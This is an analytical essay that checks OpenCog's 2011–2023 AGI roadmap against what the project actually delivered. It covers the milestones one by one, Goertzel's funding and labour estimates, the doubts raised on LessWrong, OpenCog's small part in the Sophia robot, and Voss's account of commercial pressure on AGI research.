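The schedule's weak point is the step from toddler to adult. A three-year-old's brain will keep maturing, so the child can learn algebra later. A program that performs like a three-year-old might have reached the limit of its design, in which case more teaching would not help. Passing a toddler's tests would not show whether the program could keep developing. A better test would measure how fast it learned things its developers had not prepared it for, and whether it slowed down as the material got harder.

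### The roadmap for 2011–2023

OpenCog's roadmap for 2011–2023 divided the way to human-level AGI and beyond into six periods.

| Period | Title |
|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | A Proto-AGI Virtual Agent |
| 2013–2014 | A Complete, Integrated Proto-AGI Mind |
| 2015–2016 | Advanced Learning and Reasoning |
| 2017–2018 | AGI Experts |
| 2019–2021 | Full-On Human Level AGI |
| 2021–2023 | Advanced Self-Improvement |

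The milestones within these periods are specific enough to check individually, but the developers gave no test for "Full-On Human Level AGI". The default standard, an adult's range of abilities, is a fair reading of the phrase. The deadline is the end of 2021.

The developers attached three caveats to the schedule. First, the project had several funders with their own goals, so some tasks would happen earlier or later than planned. Second, the schedule was a compromise between ambition and realism. The developers could have started many of the 2013–2014 tasks immediately if they had had more staff. With enough extra funding they could speed up the schedule, though they had not worked out by how much. Third, the dates depended on the ideas in *Building Better Minds*, a long manuscript about the design, being at least approximately correct. If the ideas were badly wrong or incomplete, the developers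 might have to revise the timeline and extend it substantially.

The caveat about staff matters most for scoring. If extra money would have brought human-level AGI sooner than 2021, then the 2021 date assumed no extra money. The developers had already allowed for their shortage of staff by postponing tasks. They could still blame missing the date on a collapse in their existing funding, but not on the lack of a large new investment.

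The caveat about the ideas does not make the forecast conditional either, because every forecaster assumes that his reasoning is roughly right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain "if my model is correct" is still wrong if the day is dry. But the developers deserve credit for saying in advance that a long delay might mean the design was wrong.

The more detailed plan for 2011 and 2012 complicates this reading. In OpenCog's *Roadmap*, a wiki page last modified on 5 March 2011, the developers wrote that current funding should be enough for most of its milestones. Others depended on a fundraising drive planned for that year. These were broadly the milestones involving computer vision and language, for which the project wanted to hire staff. The developers said they would identify each one, but the page doesn't mark any.

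The long roadmap's first period included both vision and language, so the claim that money could only speed up the work was not quite true even for the first two years. A defender could even argue that the whole schedule depended on the fundraising drive, since a human-level mind needs language.

It would be a large exception, however, for the developers to leave out of a list of caveats that discussed funding at length.

 

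Other people were already working on both problems. Xiamen University was paying for work on DeSTIN and had sponsored students working on language. A government-funded project in Hong Kong was building game characters meant to speak and understand English. It seems that some early tasks in vision and language depended on new money but the 2021 date did not.

OpenCog had not produced human-level AI by the end of 2021, so it missed the end date of its schedule. By then its developers had begun to rewrite the framework under the name Hyperon.

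### Forecasts before and after the roadmap

Goertzel's first forecast for the new design was a comment under a blog post dated 26 August 2008. The Singularity Institute was still paying some of OpenCog's developers when he wrote it, so it probably dates from that August or soon after. He thought it reasonably likely that OpenCogPrime could lead to human-level AGI in three to ten years, or between 2011 and 2018. He called this his best judgment and claimed no certainty. If the estimate proved wrong by a factor of five, which would stretch ten years to fifty, he would consider the work about equally worthwhile. Only a factor of ten would make him hesitate.

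He also estimated the funding needed, which he had seldom done before. He said $10 million a year for a decade would be ample, and $1.5 million a year might bring "amazing results" in as little as three years. Nobody is known to have given the project $10 million a year for a decade, so the verdict on the full forecast is "condition not fulfilled". He said that, as far as he could recall, all his forecasts for his own work had assumed adequate funding, but the roadmap published about two and a half years later did not assume it.

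Two further forecasts come from funding proposals in the files the US Justice Department released on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The proposals are evidence of what Goertzel thought the work would require, but they do not establish whether anyone funded it.

In *OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, a rough draft from 2011, Goertzel and Yu proposed to reach the level of a child of three or four by the end of 2015, with about 15 full-time staff in Hong Kong and $3 million over four years. They conjectured that "Human Level Plus" AGI might follow around 2023. In *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal*, dated 2 December 2013, Goertzel asked for 80 staff and $80 million to reach human level within eight years. The team would spend five years building a machine with the intelligence of a child of three to five, then three years teaching it. Work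 starting in January 2014 would have finished at the end of 2021.

In the autumn of 2010, Goertzel had also estimated that building an AI with a toddler's abilities would take 33 people five years. The table gives the estimates in person-years.

| When said | Goal | Time | Staff | Cost | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2010 | Toddler | 5 years | 33 | $25 million in the US | 165 |
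| 2011 | Child of 3–4 | 4 years | About 15 | $3 million | About 60 |
| December 2013 | Child of 3–5 | 5 years | 80 | About $45 million | Up to 400 |
| December 2013 | Human level | 8 years | 80 | $80 million | Up to 640 |

Lower wages explain much of the fall in estimated cost between 2010 and 2011, since most of the new developers in Hong Kong would have earned $25,000 a year. They do not explain why the estimated labour fell by almost two-thirds and then rose more than sixfold by the end of 2013. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because some of the 80 staff would have worked on applications. Even so, such large swings in three years suggest that Goertzel had no reliable way to estimate the work.

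The 2011 draft is also hard to reconcile with the public roadmap. The roadmap set toddler-level intelligence as a goal for 2011–2012 and human-level AGI for 2019–2021, while the draft allowed until 2015 for the first and put its version of the second around 2023. Extra money was supposed to speed up the work, yet the draft was a proposal for $3 million in funding and its schedule was slower. Its toddler-level system may have been more capable, since it was to control robots as well as virtual characters. If that doesn't explain the difference, one of the two schedules was much too optimistic or much too cautious.

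The roadmap's more serious problem was staffing. The Hong Kong project had six programmers in 2011. If all six had stayed from the start of that year to the end of 2021, they would have put in 66 person-years. Tripling that to allow for contributors elsewhere gives 198 person-years, less than a third of what Goertzel asked for in his 2013 proposal to reach the same level by about the same date. The roadmap was realistic only if the team grew a great deal or the work was much easier than he later thought.

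### The argument on LessWrong

Readers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality with close ties to the Singularity Institute, were sceptical of the schedule. Alexander Kruel reported in his post *Ben Goertzel on Charity* that Goertzel, asked which charity he would give $100,000 to, had chosen OpenCog. Comments on the post date it to about spring 2011.

One commenter, who said he knew more about software than about AI, argued that even a team with the right idea could not build an AGI with the programming tools of the day. He compared it to building an aeroplane with Neolithic tools. Another reader replied that people understand both aeroplanes and Neolithic tools, but nobody understood AGI well enough to know which tools were needed to build it.

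The critic then argued that OpenCog could succeed only if an AGI program simple enough for existing technology was possible and if this team knew how to build it. He thought each condition unlikely and the combination extremely unlikely. This is a stronger argument because it does not require knowing what an AGI looks like. If each condition had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of both would be one in a hundred, and the chance of meeting a 2021 deadline would be even lower.

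An OpenCog developer objected that the roadmap did not promise AGI in "a few years". The critic quoted the line about 2019–2021 and replied that even AGI in a decade was "a very extraordinary claim" that needed extraordinary evidence.

A member of the Hong Kong team replied that the team had to show both that the design would work once finished and that they could finish it within a decade. He supported the first claim with papers and talks that offered intuitive arguments, mathematics and experimental results, but conceded that they did not amount to a proof. For the second, he wrote that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough and could run on existing hardware. But he also said that it was not realistic to estimate the exact number of years, and that the work was unlikely to need more than about 20, "given adequate funding".

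That defended a different forecast. Twenty years from 2011 is 2031, and the roadmap included neither that date nor that condition. His claim about breakthroughs also assumed what the critic doubted. A schedule was reasonable if only labour remained, but Armstrong and Sotala's warning that people are bad at predicting new insights applies equally to predicting that none will be needed.

Another commenter gave the ten-year claim about a 12% chance and called it ambitious but "not that extraordinary". OpenCog's developers would have been easier to judge if they had published a probability of their own, because a miss counts heavily against someone who gave an 80% chance of success but not against someone who gave 12%.

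One reader also complained that Novamente was holding back essential components, so outsiders could not use the released code. The developers denied it, and the reader acknowledged that he had last downloaded the code in November 2009. One developer made the more damaging admission that, apart from the Hong Kong team and some students in Xiamen, people contributed only through loosely related contracts, which did not always advance OpenCog itself.

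## The OpenCog roadmap checked stage by stage

The first milestones in OpenCog's roadmap were due at the end of 2012, although its critics on LessWrong were arguing about a date ten years away. The developers listed about 30 milestones. Twenty of them, two to six from each of the six periods, are enough to test the schedule. The deadline for each milestone is the end of the last year of its period.

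Much of the evidence comes from the developers, who have said openly which parts of their code they abandoned. Where they published nothing about a milestone, the verdict is based on the lack of any known report, as it was for de Garis's artificial brain project at Xiamen.

### 2011–2012: a toddler in a game world

The first goal was a video-game character with "toddler-level" intelligence. The developers insisted that it would learn from a human player and apply what it learned in richer settings, unlike the "Blocks World" programs common around 1970, which moved simulated blocks according to rules their programmers had written in advance.

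On OpenCog's wiki, they divided the two years into five versions:

- **0.4, 15 July 2011.** A character learns about a world of blocks by imitating a player, answers simple questions and expresses its emotional state. The team makes a video of 5–10 minutes for the AGI-11 conference.
- **0.5, 1 October 2011.** The same abilities become more robust, and the public gets an alpha release with tutorials.
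- **0.6, 1 March 2012.** The character plays hide-and-seek, builds hiding places between rounds and holds fuller conversations. The vision system, DeSTIN, supplies it with concepts.
- **0.7, 1 June 2012.** The character does much the same things more reliably.
- **1.0, 31 December 2012.** Outside developers get a dependable engine for making game characters.

Hide-and-seek was a good choice of test because a player who hides has to work out what the seeker can see and where the seeker will look. But as with Voss's tests, to be fair it would have had to include something the programmers had not prepared for, such as an unfamiliar world.

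The team was working towards this. Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects, preserves a blog entry from the time of the conference in which the developers said they were "very busy" with the code for controlling characters and with their virtual learning environment. But there appears to be no published account of a character playing hide-and-seek, or of an OpenCog release numbered 1.0 in 2012. The developers had warned that version numbers would not always match public releases, but that does not excuse the absence of 1.0, because the roadmap lists it as a release and they intended to market it.

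DeSTIN's progress is easier to establish. The developers planned to finish connecting it to OpenCog in version 0.6. Yet *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence Using the OpenCog AGI Architecture*, a timeline for May 2013 to April 2015, schedules an "initial integration" of DeSTIN with OpenCog and a robot by October 2013, and completion by April 2014. The robot was a new complication, but the team also still had to test and tune the system on pictures, which does not require a robot.

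The same timeline shows that toddler-level intelligence was still a goal in 2013. The team planned to measure it with the WPPSI, an intelligence test for children aged about two and a half to seven. The robot would attempt the vocabulary questions by October 2013, picture naming and comprehension by April 2014, and block patterns and puzzles by April 2015. The WPPSI was a much better test than a video because psychologists know how children of each age score on it. No results seem to have been published.

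The roadmap also included simple English dialogue, in which the character would answer questions, take instructions and ask for clarification. This goal can generously be rated "partly met", because OpenCog had inherited software for analysing English and Goertzel's virtual dog of 2009 had used its surroundings to interpret ambiguous remarks. However, there is no known evidence that the character asked clarifying questions, and in 2013 following simple instructions was still a future milestone for the robot.

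### 2013–2014: robots, language and a shared memory

By the end of 2014 OpenCog was supposed to control a robot, with testing in Xiamen University's robot laboratory. The developers turned instead to humanoids made by Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company. In *A software architecture for generally intelligent humanoid robotics*, Goertzel, Hanson and Yu outlined a framework that would combine a robot's perceptions, coordinate its actions and let a system such as OpenCog direct it.

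The code came slightly later than forecast. The repository for the robot's senses and movements dates from April 2015, according to *Eva Robot ROS Sensory+Motor API*, an entry in the Ecosyste.ms index of open-source software. The developers reported using the code daily that year.

Language learning was further behind. The roadmap set the end of 2014 as the deadline for experience to modify "all levels" of the language system. In practice, the main repository contained what its developers called a crude processing pipeline, including a program for converting English into logic. Research on learning grammar from raw text came later. Such a program might group "cat" and "dog" in one class because both appear after "the" and before "sleeps", then infer rules for combining classes. In 2018 Goertzel was still planning to add these methods to the robots. The research was worthwhile but years late,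 and learning from a body of text is narrower than learning by talking to people.

The third goal was a huge, permanent memory that every new copy of OpenCog would synchronise with when it started up. If one robot learned that glasses break, the next would know it from the beginning. OpenCog did have the AtomSpace, a database that could store and share knowledge over a network and was still in active use in 2025. But the goal also required the knowledge to fill it, and OpenCog's developers later named scalability as one of the system's main limitations. In early 2019 a mailing-list post stated, among other things, that OpenCog had no knowledge base. Vepstas, the developer who wrote OpenCog's pattern matcher, replied that the post was "very nice" and that he and its writer were on the same wavelength. His agreement was general, so it does not settle whether OpenCog had a knowledge base, but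 no evidence of the promised memory has emerged.

Version 2.0 was also due by the end of 2014, and no such release is known.

The developers also planned to "seek to establish" OpenCog in advanced AI courses at six or more universities. This goal is too vague to score, because writing to six departments would have met it. Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Xiamen University contributed research, but that does not show that they taught OpenCog. Ecosyste.ms counted 723 copies of the main repository on GitHub in October 2024 but did not record how they were used.

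One milestone from this period counts as met. The developers promised research and development on a single engine for applying inference rules, to replace several separate ones. This kind of engine takes a rule, such as "if A implies B, and B implies C, then A implies C", looks for facts that fit it and adds the conclusion to memory. They built the Unified Rule Engine, and PLN came to depend on it. The milestone was easy to meet because it required only research and development. The date of the first working version is uncertain.

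### How much of Sophia was OpenCog

Hanson's best-known robot is Sophia, which became famous in 2017 when Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship. Goertzel was the company's chief scientist, but Sophia usually didn't use his AGI research when it talked, although many people who watched it must have thought it did.

In 2018 Goertzel said that the company had used three systems to control Sophia. The first played back speeches people had written in advance. The second was a chatbot that chose among many template replies, and sometimes took a reply from the internet or generated one partly at random. The third was OpenCog, which he described as "still mostly in R&D phase". Most of Sophia's public appearances had used the first two.

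Quartz similarly reported that people supplied Sophia's lines for its appearances with the television host Jimmy Fallon and at the United Nations, though the software might have decided when to deliver them. Goertzel said he and David Hanson, the company's founder, preferred to talk to Sophia when they could not predict the answer. But unpredictability is weak evidence of thought, because a chatbot with enough templates can also surprise its makers.

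| Occasion | What controlled the robot | OpenCog's part |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared speeches, and some interviews with questions supplied in advance | A script | None |
| Most other public conversations | A chatbot with template replies | None |
| Sophia at the AGI conference, 2016 | OpenCog's dialogue system, using statistical models trained on Philip K. Dick's novels | Brought the generated text into a conversation |
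| Han, another Hanson robot, 2016 | PLN, for the reasoning | Drew simple logical conclusions |
| Sophia as a meditation guide, pilot study, autumn 2017 | A simple chatbot-style script | None |
| Sophia as a meditation guide, larger study, 2018 | OpenCog | Coordinated perception, action and language |

Han reasoned in syllogisms like "All robots are machines, Han is a robot, therefore Han is a machine." Goertzel called the logic trivial and the demonstration mostly an early exercise in connecting systems.

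A script ran the pilot meditation study, but a reader could easily assume that OpenCog did, because *Loving AI* (2017) names the OpenCog Foundation as one of three partners in the project, with Hanson Robotics and a Californian research institute. Goertzel said that even the larger study was not "a highly sophisticated use" of OpenCog.

When OpenCog controlled a robot, other software handled much of the perception. According to *ros-behavior-scripting*, the documentation for OpenCog's robot code, OpenCog received the positions of visible faces, the names of people an external program recognised, and the direction and loudness of sounds. The face tracker recognised familiar people "only with difficulty". The developers wanted a much better visual system and still planned to add detection of laughter and applause.

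*A Neuro Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot* (2020) describes a later version, in which standard vision software found people, Google's speech recognition and other programs transcribed their speech, and the company Cereproc supplied the voice. Hanson's flexible artificial skin made the expressions lifelike. OpenCog therefore contributed little to the parts of Sophia most likely to impress an audience.

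### 2015–2016: out of the laboratory

The roadmap's next robot milestone, control of a humanoid "outside the robot lab within rich environments" by the end of 2016, was only partly met. Sophia held an OpenCog-driven conversation outside the laboratory at that year's AGI conference, and the sensory code was in daily use. But talking on a stage is much easier for a robot than moving around a busy street or a kitchen. Goertzel also said in 2018 that OpenCog had "finally", within the last few months, become a stable way to control the robots in real time, which means it was not yet stable in 2016.

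For biology, the developers promised a system that could reason by combining facts from research papers with patterns from experimental data. For example, if a paper reported that one gene regulates another, and a dataset showed that the second gene was unusually active in long-lived people, the system might infer that the first gene was worth studying in ageing research.

OpenCog produced software for genomics and proteomics, the study of proteins, and two companies, MOZI and Rejuve.bio, used it. By 2018 Goertzel was citing biomedical work as one area where OpenCog had practical value. There is no evidence that the software extracted knowledge from papers as well as data, and the developers still list it among their immature projects. "Partly met" is a fair rating if the software existed in some form by the end of 2016, which is likely but not certain.

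The last milestone chosen from this period, "initial experimentation" with proving mathematical theorems, is too vague to score. One afternoon's work could count as an experiment, and a generous judge might even count Han's syllogism.

### 2017–2023: from expert systems to self-improvement

The milestones for 2017–2018 were much more ambitious. An artificial scientist would run a small molecular biology laboratory by itself, designing experiments, operating the equipment and describing the results in English. A household robot would do basic chores on request and share what it learned with other robots. A virtual assistant would accompany its employer online and in augmented reality, offering guidance as needed.

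OpenCog had none of these by the end of 2018. It had software for biology but no known laboratory to run, and the team had only just achieved stable control of robots that mainly talked. The meditation guide was perhaps the closest thing to an assistant, but it did only one narrow job.

The roadmap for 2019–2021 required the team to combine the scientist, the robot and the assistant in one mind, then teach it enough programming to improve parts of itself. The team did not have these three specialists, so it could not combine them. In the summer of 2020, the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed OpenCog as one of 72 active AGI projects. It was not among the four largest, which included DeepMind and OpenAI.

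A notice on OpenCog's main code repository describes the code as obsolete as of 2021 and "very far from" AGI. Some tests failed and some of the code would no longer compile. The developers had moved the best-maintained parts elsewhere, so the notice does not mean that all of OpenCog had stopped working. They also pointed to ROCCA, a separate system that combined OpenCog components to control an agent in the video game Minecraft. ROCCA learned by finding patterns in its experience and reasoned with PLN. This was close to the plan for the toddler of 2011–2012.

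In the final period, ending in 2023, OpenCog was to improve its own code more substantially and go through trial cycles of self-improvement in a restricted setting. By then Goertzel's team was working on Hyperon, a largely new version. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the system as "in-progress" and discusses self-improvement as a prospect.

Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, could help because it stores programs in the same memory as facts. In one example, the memory contains the statement "Sophia is a robot", and a query for anything that is a robot returns "I know Sophia the robot". The rules for answering queries can also be stored there, so a program can find and rewrite them, including its own.

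To improve itself, a program must be able to identify which changes to its code would make it better, as well as make them. A text editor can open and change its own source code, but it has no way to identify improvements. Hyperon would need to understand its own design or have a reliable way to test each change. The milestones for 2021–2023 required Hyperon to improve itself in practice, and no report shows that it did.

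### Twenty milestones and their verdicts

| Due by the end of | Milestone | What OpenCog had by then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Toddler-level game character | Code for controlling characters in a virtual world | Missed |
| 2012 | Simple English dialogue | Software for analysing sentences; earlier demonstrations with a virtual dog | Partly met |
| 2012 | DeSTIN recognises objects and events for OpenCog | An unfinished connection | Missed |
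| 2012 | Version 1.0 | No known release | Missed, on the published record |
| 2014 | Robot control | A design and perhaps a prototype; code in daily use from 2015 | Missed by up to a year |
| 2014 | Language system learns from experience at all levels | A crude processing pipeline | Missed |
| 2014 | Large, permanent, shared knowledge store | The AtomSpace, but no known store of this kind | Missed, on the published record |
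| 2014 | Research on a general rule engine | Work that led to the Unified Rule Engine | Met |
| 2014 | Version 2.0 | No known release | Missed, on the published record |
| 2014 | "Seek to establish" OpenCog in courses at six universities | Research partners | Too vague to score |
| 2016 | Humanoid robots outside the laboratory | Conversation on a conference stage | Partly met |
| 2016 | Reasoning that combines papers and data | Probably an early version of the genomics software | Partly met |
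| 2016 | First experiments in theorem-proving | A trivial syllogism | Too vague to score |
| 2018 | Artificial scientist runs a small biology laboratory | Biological software | Missed |
| 2018 | Robot does basic household tasks | Robots that held conversations | Missed |
| 2018 | Virtual assistant | A meditation guide | Missed |
| 2021 | One integrated, human-level mind | Separate components | Missed |
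| 2021 | That mind learns to program and improves parts of itself | No such mind | Missed |
| 2023 | More significant improvement of its own code | Hyperon, unfinished | Missed |
| 2023 | Trial cycles of self-improvement | A language that lets programs rewrite themselves | Missed |

OpenCog met one milestone, partly met three and missed 14. Two others were too vague to score. If robot control were raised to "partly met" because the code was only slightly late, OpenCog would still have missed 13.

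Seven of the 14 misses were milestones due from 2018 onwards, and all seven needed a system that could learn a wide range of things and use them reliably, which is roughly what the toddler was meant to be. Without the toddler, these later failures were nearly certain, so they add little evidence about the quality of the team's work. The first three periods are more informative. They include every success and partial success, but also seven misses out of 13 milestones.

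On OpenCog's status page in May 2026, the developers described the AtomSpace as active and stable, and the language-learning code as "mature", though it still processed data in batches. They listed PLN, the rule engine, the attention system, most of the language software and the Hanson robot code under "fossils", experiments that had been educational and fun but "unworkable". They also listed the original MOSES there, but were working on a version for the AtomSpace. On the wiki's home page, *The Open Cognition Project*, they suggest treating the many obsolete pages as "examples of how not to do things".

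Not everyone on the project considers these ideas "unworkable". Goertzel's Hyperon team intends to build new versions of PLN, MOSES and the attention system in MeTTa, so it evidently thinks at least some of the ideas were sound. The only milestone OpenCog fully met led to an engine its developers later abandoned.

### What other groups' systems could do

Another group's success helps show which tasks were feasible with the technology of the time, but it does not change OpenCog's score.

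| Task | Another group's system by OpenCog's deadline | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dialogue about a simulated world | Yes: SHRDLU, around 1970 | Yes |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Yes: a University of Toronto neural network, 2012 | Yes |
| Answering questions from a large store of text | Yes: IBM's Watson, 2011 | Yes |
| Proving mathematical theorems | Yes: a program settled a long-standing problem in algebra in 1996 | Yes |
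| Running a biology laboratory | In part: the robot Adam, 2009 | In part |
| Basic household tasks on request | No | In part |
| Writing useful programs | In part: OpenAI's Codex, 2021 | Yes |
| Most of the paid work adults do | No | No |

Several of these systems would have failed OpenCog's milestones as its developers meant them. SHRDLU could discuss and move simulated blocks, and ask what a person meant, but it relied on rules written in advance. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them, but it could not have taken up a different branch of biology by itself. OpenCog's early tasks were feasible one at a time. The hard part was building a single general system that learned all these things, as the developers wanted.

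Among the entries for 2026, the evidence is strongest for theorem-proving. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The evidence for household work is weaker. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms they had not seen before, but the robots still made mistakes. In biology, software can now plan experiments and laboratory robots can carry them out, but people generally still prepare and supervise the work.

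### Was the failure visible by 2013?

The schedule failed in its first period. The earliest failure with a clear date is DeSTIN's connection to OpenCog, which the team was due to finish by 1 March 2012 and still had not finished when the robot timeline began in May 2013. At that point the developers were also still aiming for the toddler-level intelligence they had promised for 2012.

Outsiders had less evidence. They could see at the start of 2013 that version 1.0 had not appeared, but software is often late, and the delay did not show which parts were in trouble. The robot timeline is in the same released files as Goertzel's funding proposals, so most people following OpenCog at the time may never have seen it. Outsiders could have downloaded the code and tried to teach a character hide-and-seek. This would have taken patience and programming skill, but it would have been a better check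 than debating the 2021 date.

The roadmap allowed 24 months, from January 2011, to reach toddler level. The robot timeline ended in April 2015, 52 months after the start. If the whole 11-year schedule had stretched in the same proportion, it would have taken nearly 24 years, and human-level AGI would have arrived in late 2034. This rough estimate is too pessimistic because a robot toddler is harder to build than a virtual one, but it also assumes that the team would keep to its new timeline.

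Goertzel's December 2013 proposal kept the same final date. It put the childhood stage at the end of 2018, six years after the roadmap's date for the toddler stage, which left three years to reach human level instead of nine. The much larger staff he was asking for might have made up some of the difference, and less work would have remained, since a five-year-old is well ahead of a toddler.

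## The reasons given for the misses, and how well they hold

Around 2021, someone on an AGI mailing list asked Goertzel why OpenCog had missed the goals in its 2011 roadmap. He replied that the project had never had the resources to do the engineering, "even if all the theory is correct". He said the design might have had other weaknesses, but thought the lack of resources was enough to explain the missed milestones. Other people who built or followed OpenCog have pointed to its computers, software and approach to language. Voss mainly blames his own missed forecasts on the need to sell products.

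### Did the forecasts assume more money?

Goertzel also wrote that the milestones "were never proposed as being achievable independently of availability of resources". The roadmap discussed resources mostly to explain that extra money would bring its dates forward. Apart from some early work on vision and language, its developers had set the dates with their existing staff in mind.

Goertzel had made a broader claim in 2008 that, as far as he could recall, all his projections about his own work leading to human-level AGI had assumed adequate funding. This was about right at the time. His April 2001 timetable for Webmind depended on new funding, and so did his five-year estimate for Novamente. His March 2001 estimate had no such condition, but it was for a first version that he expected to be stupider than people. The 2011 roadmap was the first clear exception.

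What he meant by "adequate" is harder to establish. In the autumn of 2010 he described the smallest team that he thought could make reasonably fast progress towards an AI toddler. It had ten AI developers, five programmers each for infrastructure, robotics and the virtual world, and five people for testing, documentation and administration. Goertzel, his long-time colleague Cassio Pennachin and a business manager brought the total to 33. Salaries, at an average of $130,000, came to $4.3 million a year, and hardware and an office raised the budget to $5 million. He wrote that this answer had hardly changed in five years and probably would not change much in the next five. Yet he proposed a staff of about 15 in 2011 and 80 in 2013.

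Goertzel understood why rich people who respected the project did not fund it. An investor who asked an AI expert at the local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. One who read Kurzweil would see a forecast of 2029 and might not think about investing until 2025. Goertzel believed only a spectacular demonstration would change their minds, but he needed their money to build one.

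Other researchers got past this obstacle with little money. The University of Toronto network that transformed object recognition in 2012 trained for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, and large companies were soon spending heavily on the method. OpenCog may therefore have lacked money partly because it had no striking results to show, as well as lacking results because it had little money. Goertzel answered that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of a whole brain's function. That may be true, but it also means that investors could not learn much from a partly built system and had to trust the design.

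### What happened when there was money

Goertzel described Webmind as "well-funded for a brief period". The company raised $21 million and put roughly 70 person-years into the AI Engine. It ran out of money, but the engine was already hundreds of times too slow to be taught.

In 2001 Goertzel gave mainly commercial reasons for the company's failure. In a 2023 talk that he and colleagues quote at length, he gave a technical reason for abandoning the Webmind design, saying it did not suit the computers of the time. Webmind consisted of many agents, and the software went through them one at a time, letting each perform its various functions. Novamente instead went through the thought processes one at a time, applying each to the nodes and links in a central memory. Goertzel thought Webmind's design would have suited a machine with many thousands of independent processors, while Novamente's suited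 ordinary computers, which keep the processor and the memory apart.

The five years of funding that Goertzel wished he had raised in 1998 might have paid for this redesign. But investors did not cause the mismatch, because ordinary computers already had a separate processor and memory when the company started. Webmind's well-paid team spent three years on the wrong structure, and it is unknown whether they would have succeeded with the right one.

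The next test was in Hong Kong, where in late 2010 Goertzel had almost secured enough money for "a handful of people" to work full time for two years on an application of OpenCog that he considered fairly close to AGI research. This was far less than he wanted, so the results are weak evidence of what $25 million would have achieved. They are better evidence about the roadmap, whose developers had written that current funding should cover most of the work for 2011 and 2012. The team had the money it had counted on for those milestones but still missed the toddler-level one.

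A much larger sum arrived in December 2017, when SingularityNET sold digital tokens to the public to finance itself. Goertzel was by then chief executive of SingularityNET, a marketplace where developers sell AI services to each other and to customers. According to the press release reprinted by FinSMEs (2017), buyers wanted $361 million worth of tokens, so the company capped individual contributions, and the sale raised $36 million in under a minute. In *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel was delighted to have "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

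SingularityNET's token sale raised $36 million, more than the $25 million Goertzel had wanted in 2010 to build a toddler-level AI. But SingularityNET also had a marketplace to build, and the share that reached OpenCog does not appear to be public. In his 2021 e-mail, Goertzel wrote that the processor time alone for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost substantially more than everyone had spent on OpenCog in its history. Outside estimates of that cost ran from about $5 million to $12 million. If he was right, OpenCog had received less than about $12 million from all sources, so at most about a third of the token money had gone into it by then. Webmind had raised nearly twice that $12 million in three years.

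This was a passing remark in an e-mail, so the limit is not exact, but it suggests that the token sale never tested the 2010 estimate. The money also came late, when only four years of the roadmap's schedule were left and the early stages were unfinished.

In the same e-mail, Goertzel also compared OpenCog with DeepMind, which he said had used more than $2 billion of Google's money. He meant to show how little money OpenCog had, but the comparison also casts doubt on his own estimates. In 2008 he had called $10 million a year for a decade, or $100 million in total, "ample". If that was enough, DeepMind's spending is irrelevant. But if AGI needs a budget like DeepMind's, his figure was too low by a factor of at least 20, and full funding at that level would not have made the forecast come true.

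### Labour estimated and labour spent

Person-years are a better test than dollars because they do not depend on wages. In early 2007 Goertzel thought a fully functional artificial infant would take seven to ten person-years. His 2011 proposal for a toddler implied about 60, at least six times as much. A child of three or four can do far more than a baby, which accounts for some of the difference.

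| Estimate | Person-years | Labour that bears on it | Person-years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant (early 2007) | 7–10 | Six programmers in Hong Kong, 2011–2012 | 12 | No known artificial infant |
| Toddler (2011) | About 60 | The same six, if they stayed until the end of 2021 | 66 | No toddler |
| Toddler (autumn 2010) | 165 | Three times as many, to allow for work elsewhere | 198 | No toddler |
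| Human level (December 2013) | Up to 640 | Three times as many | 198 | Not tested |

The infant estimate now looks wrong. The Hong Kong team alone put in more labour than Goertzel had allowed, on top of whatever his three full-time staff had done at Novamente, and it started with existing software. A defender could fairly reply that the Hong Kong programmers were making game characters for a funded project, and that new staff need time to learn a large system. Goertzel himself thought that at least half of a fast-moving team should already have worked on OpenCog or Novamente.

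The toddler estimates are harder to judge. Only the first two years of funding in Hong Kong are well documented, and tripling the figure is a guess meant to be generous. A small, scattered team also probably achieves less per person than a large one working together, especially on a system whose parts must interact. Goertzel's estimate of 640 person-years for human-level AI is untested, because nothing suggests that OpenCog came near that total.

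Voss gives a much lower figure for a similar goal. In *The Secret is Out*, from around the start of 2026, he reports that his team brought its latest system to the language and reasoning level of a three- or four-year-old with less than ten person-years of work. If he is right, Goertzel asked for far too much. But Voss's figure leaves out more than two decades of earlier work on the technology, and his own staff write many of the system's tests.

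### Voss's catch-22

Goertzel wanted more money. Voss's company found a way to earn money, but he concluded that this had pulled it away from AGI. He told an interviewer in Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?* that putting human knowledge directly into a system is always the quicker and cheaper way to get good results, so a business comes under tremendous pressure to make its AI narrow.

Suppose a bank wants its telephone system to handle calls about lost cards by Friday. A programmer can write the rules in a day or two, whereas a general learning system might need months of teaching before it is reliable. The rules satisfy the bank, so the company that supplied them writes more for its next customer. After a few years, the company has a good product that relies less and less on general learning.

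Voss's remedy was to keep the laboratory separate. The phone business would fund AGI Innovations, the research company he founded in 2014. But by his account, after the research prototype gave impressive demonstrations in about 2019, the company again turned to selling the technology. The staff added many hand-written rules for language, logic and business to make it dependable for call centres. Voss calls this the "Narrow AI Trap" and admits that he entered it "with eyes wide open". In late 2024 the company went back to AGI research, and its engineers removed the rules.

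Voss also reports that the commercial technology has earned more than $100 million in revenue. Spread evenly from about 2009 to 2025, that is roughly $6 million a year. At Goertzel's 2010 figure of $130,000 a person, 50 researchers would have cost $6.5 million a year, before the company paid anyone to run the telephone service. Voss could not have financed a team of that size from sales, although he could probably have afforded a smaller one.

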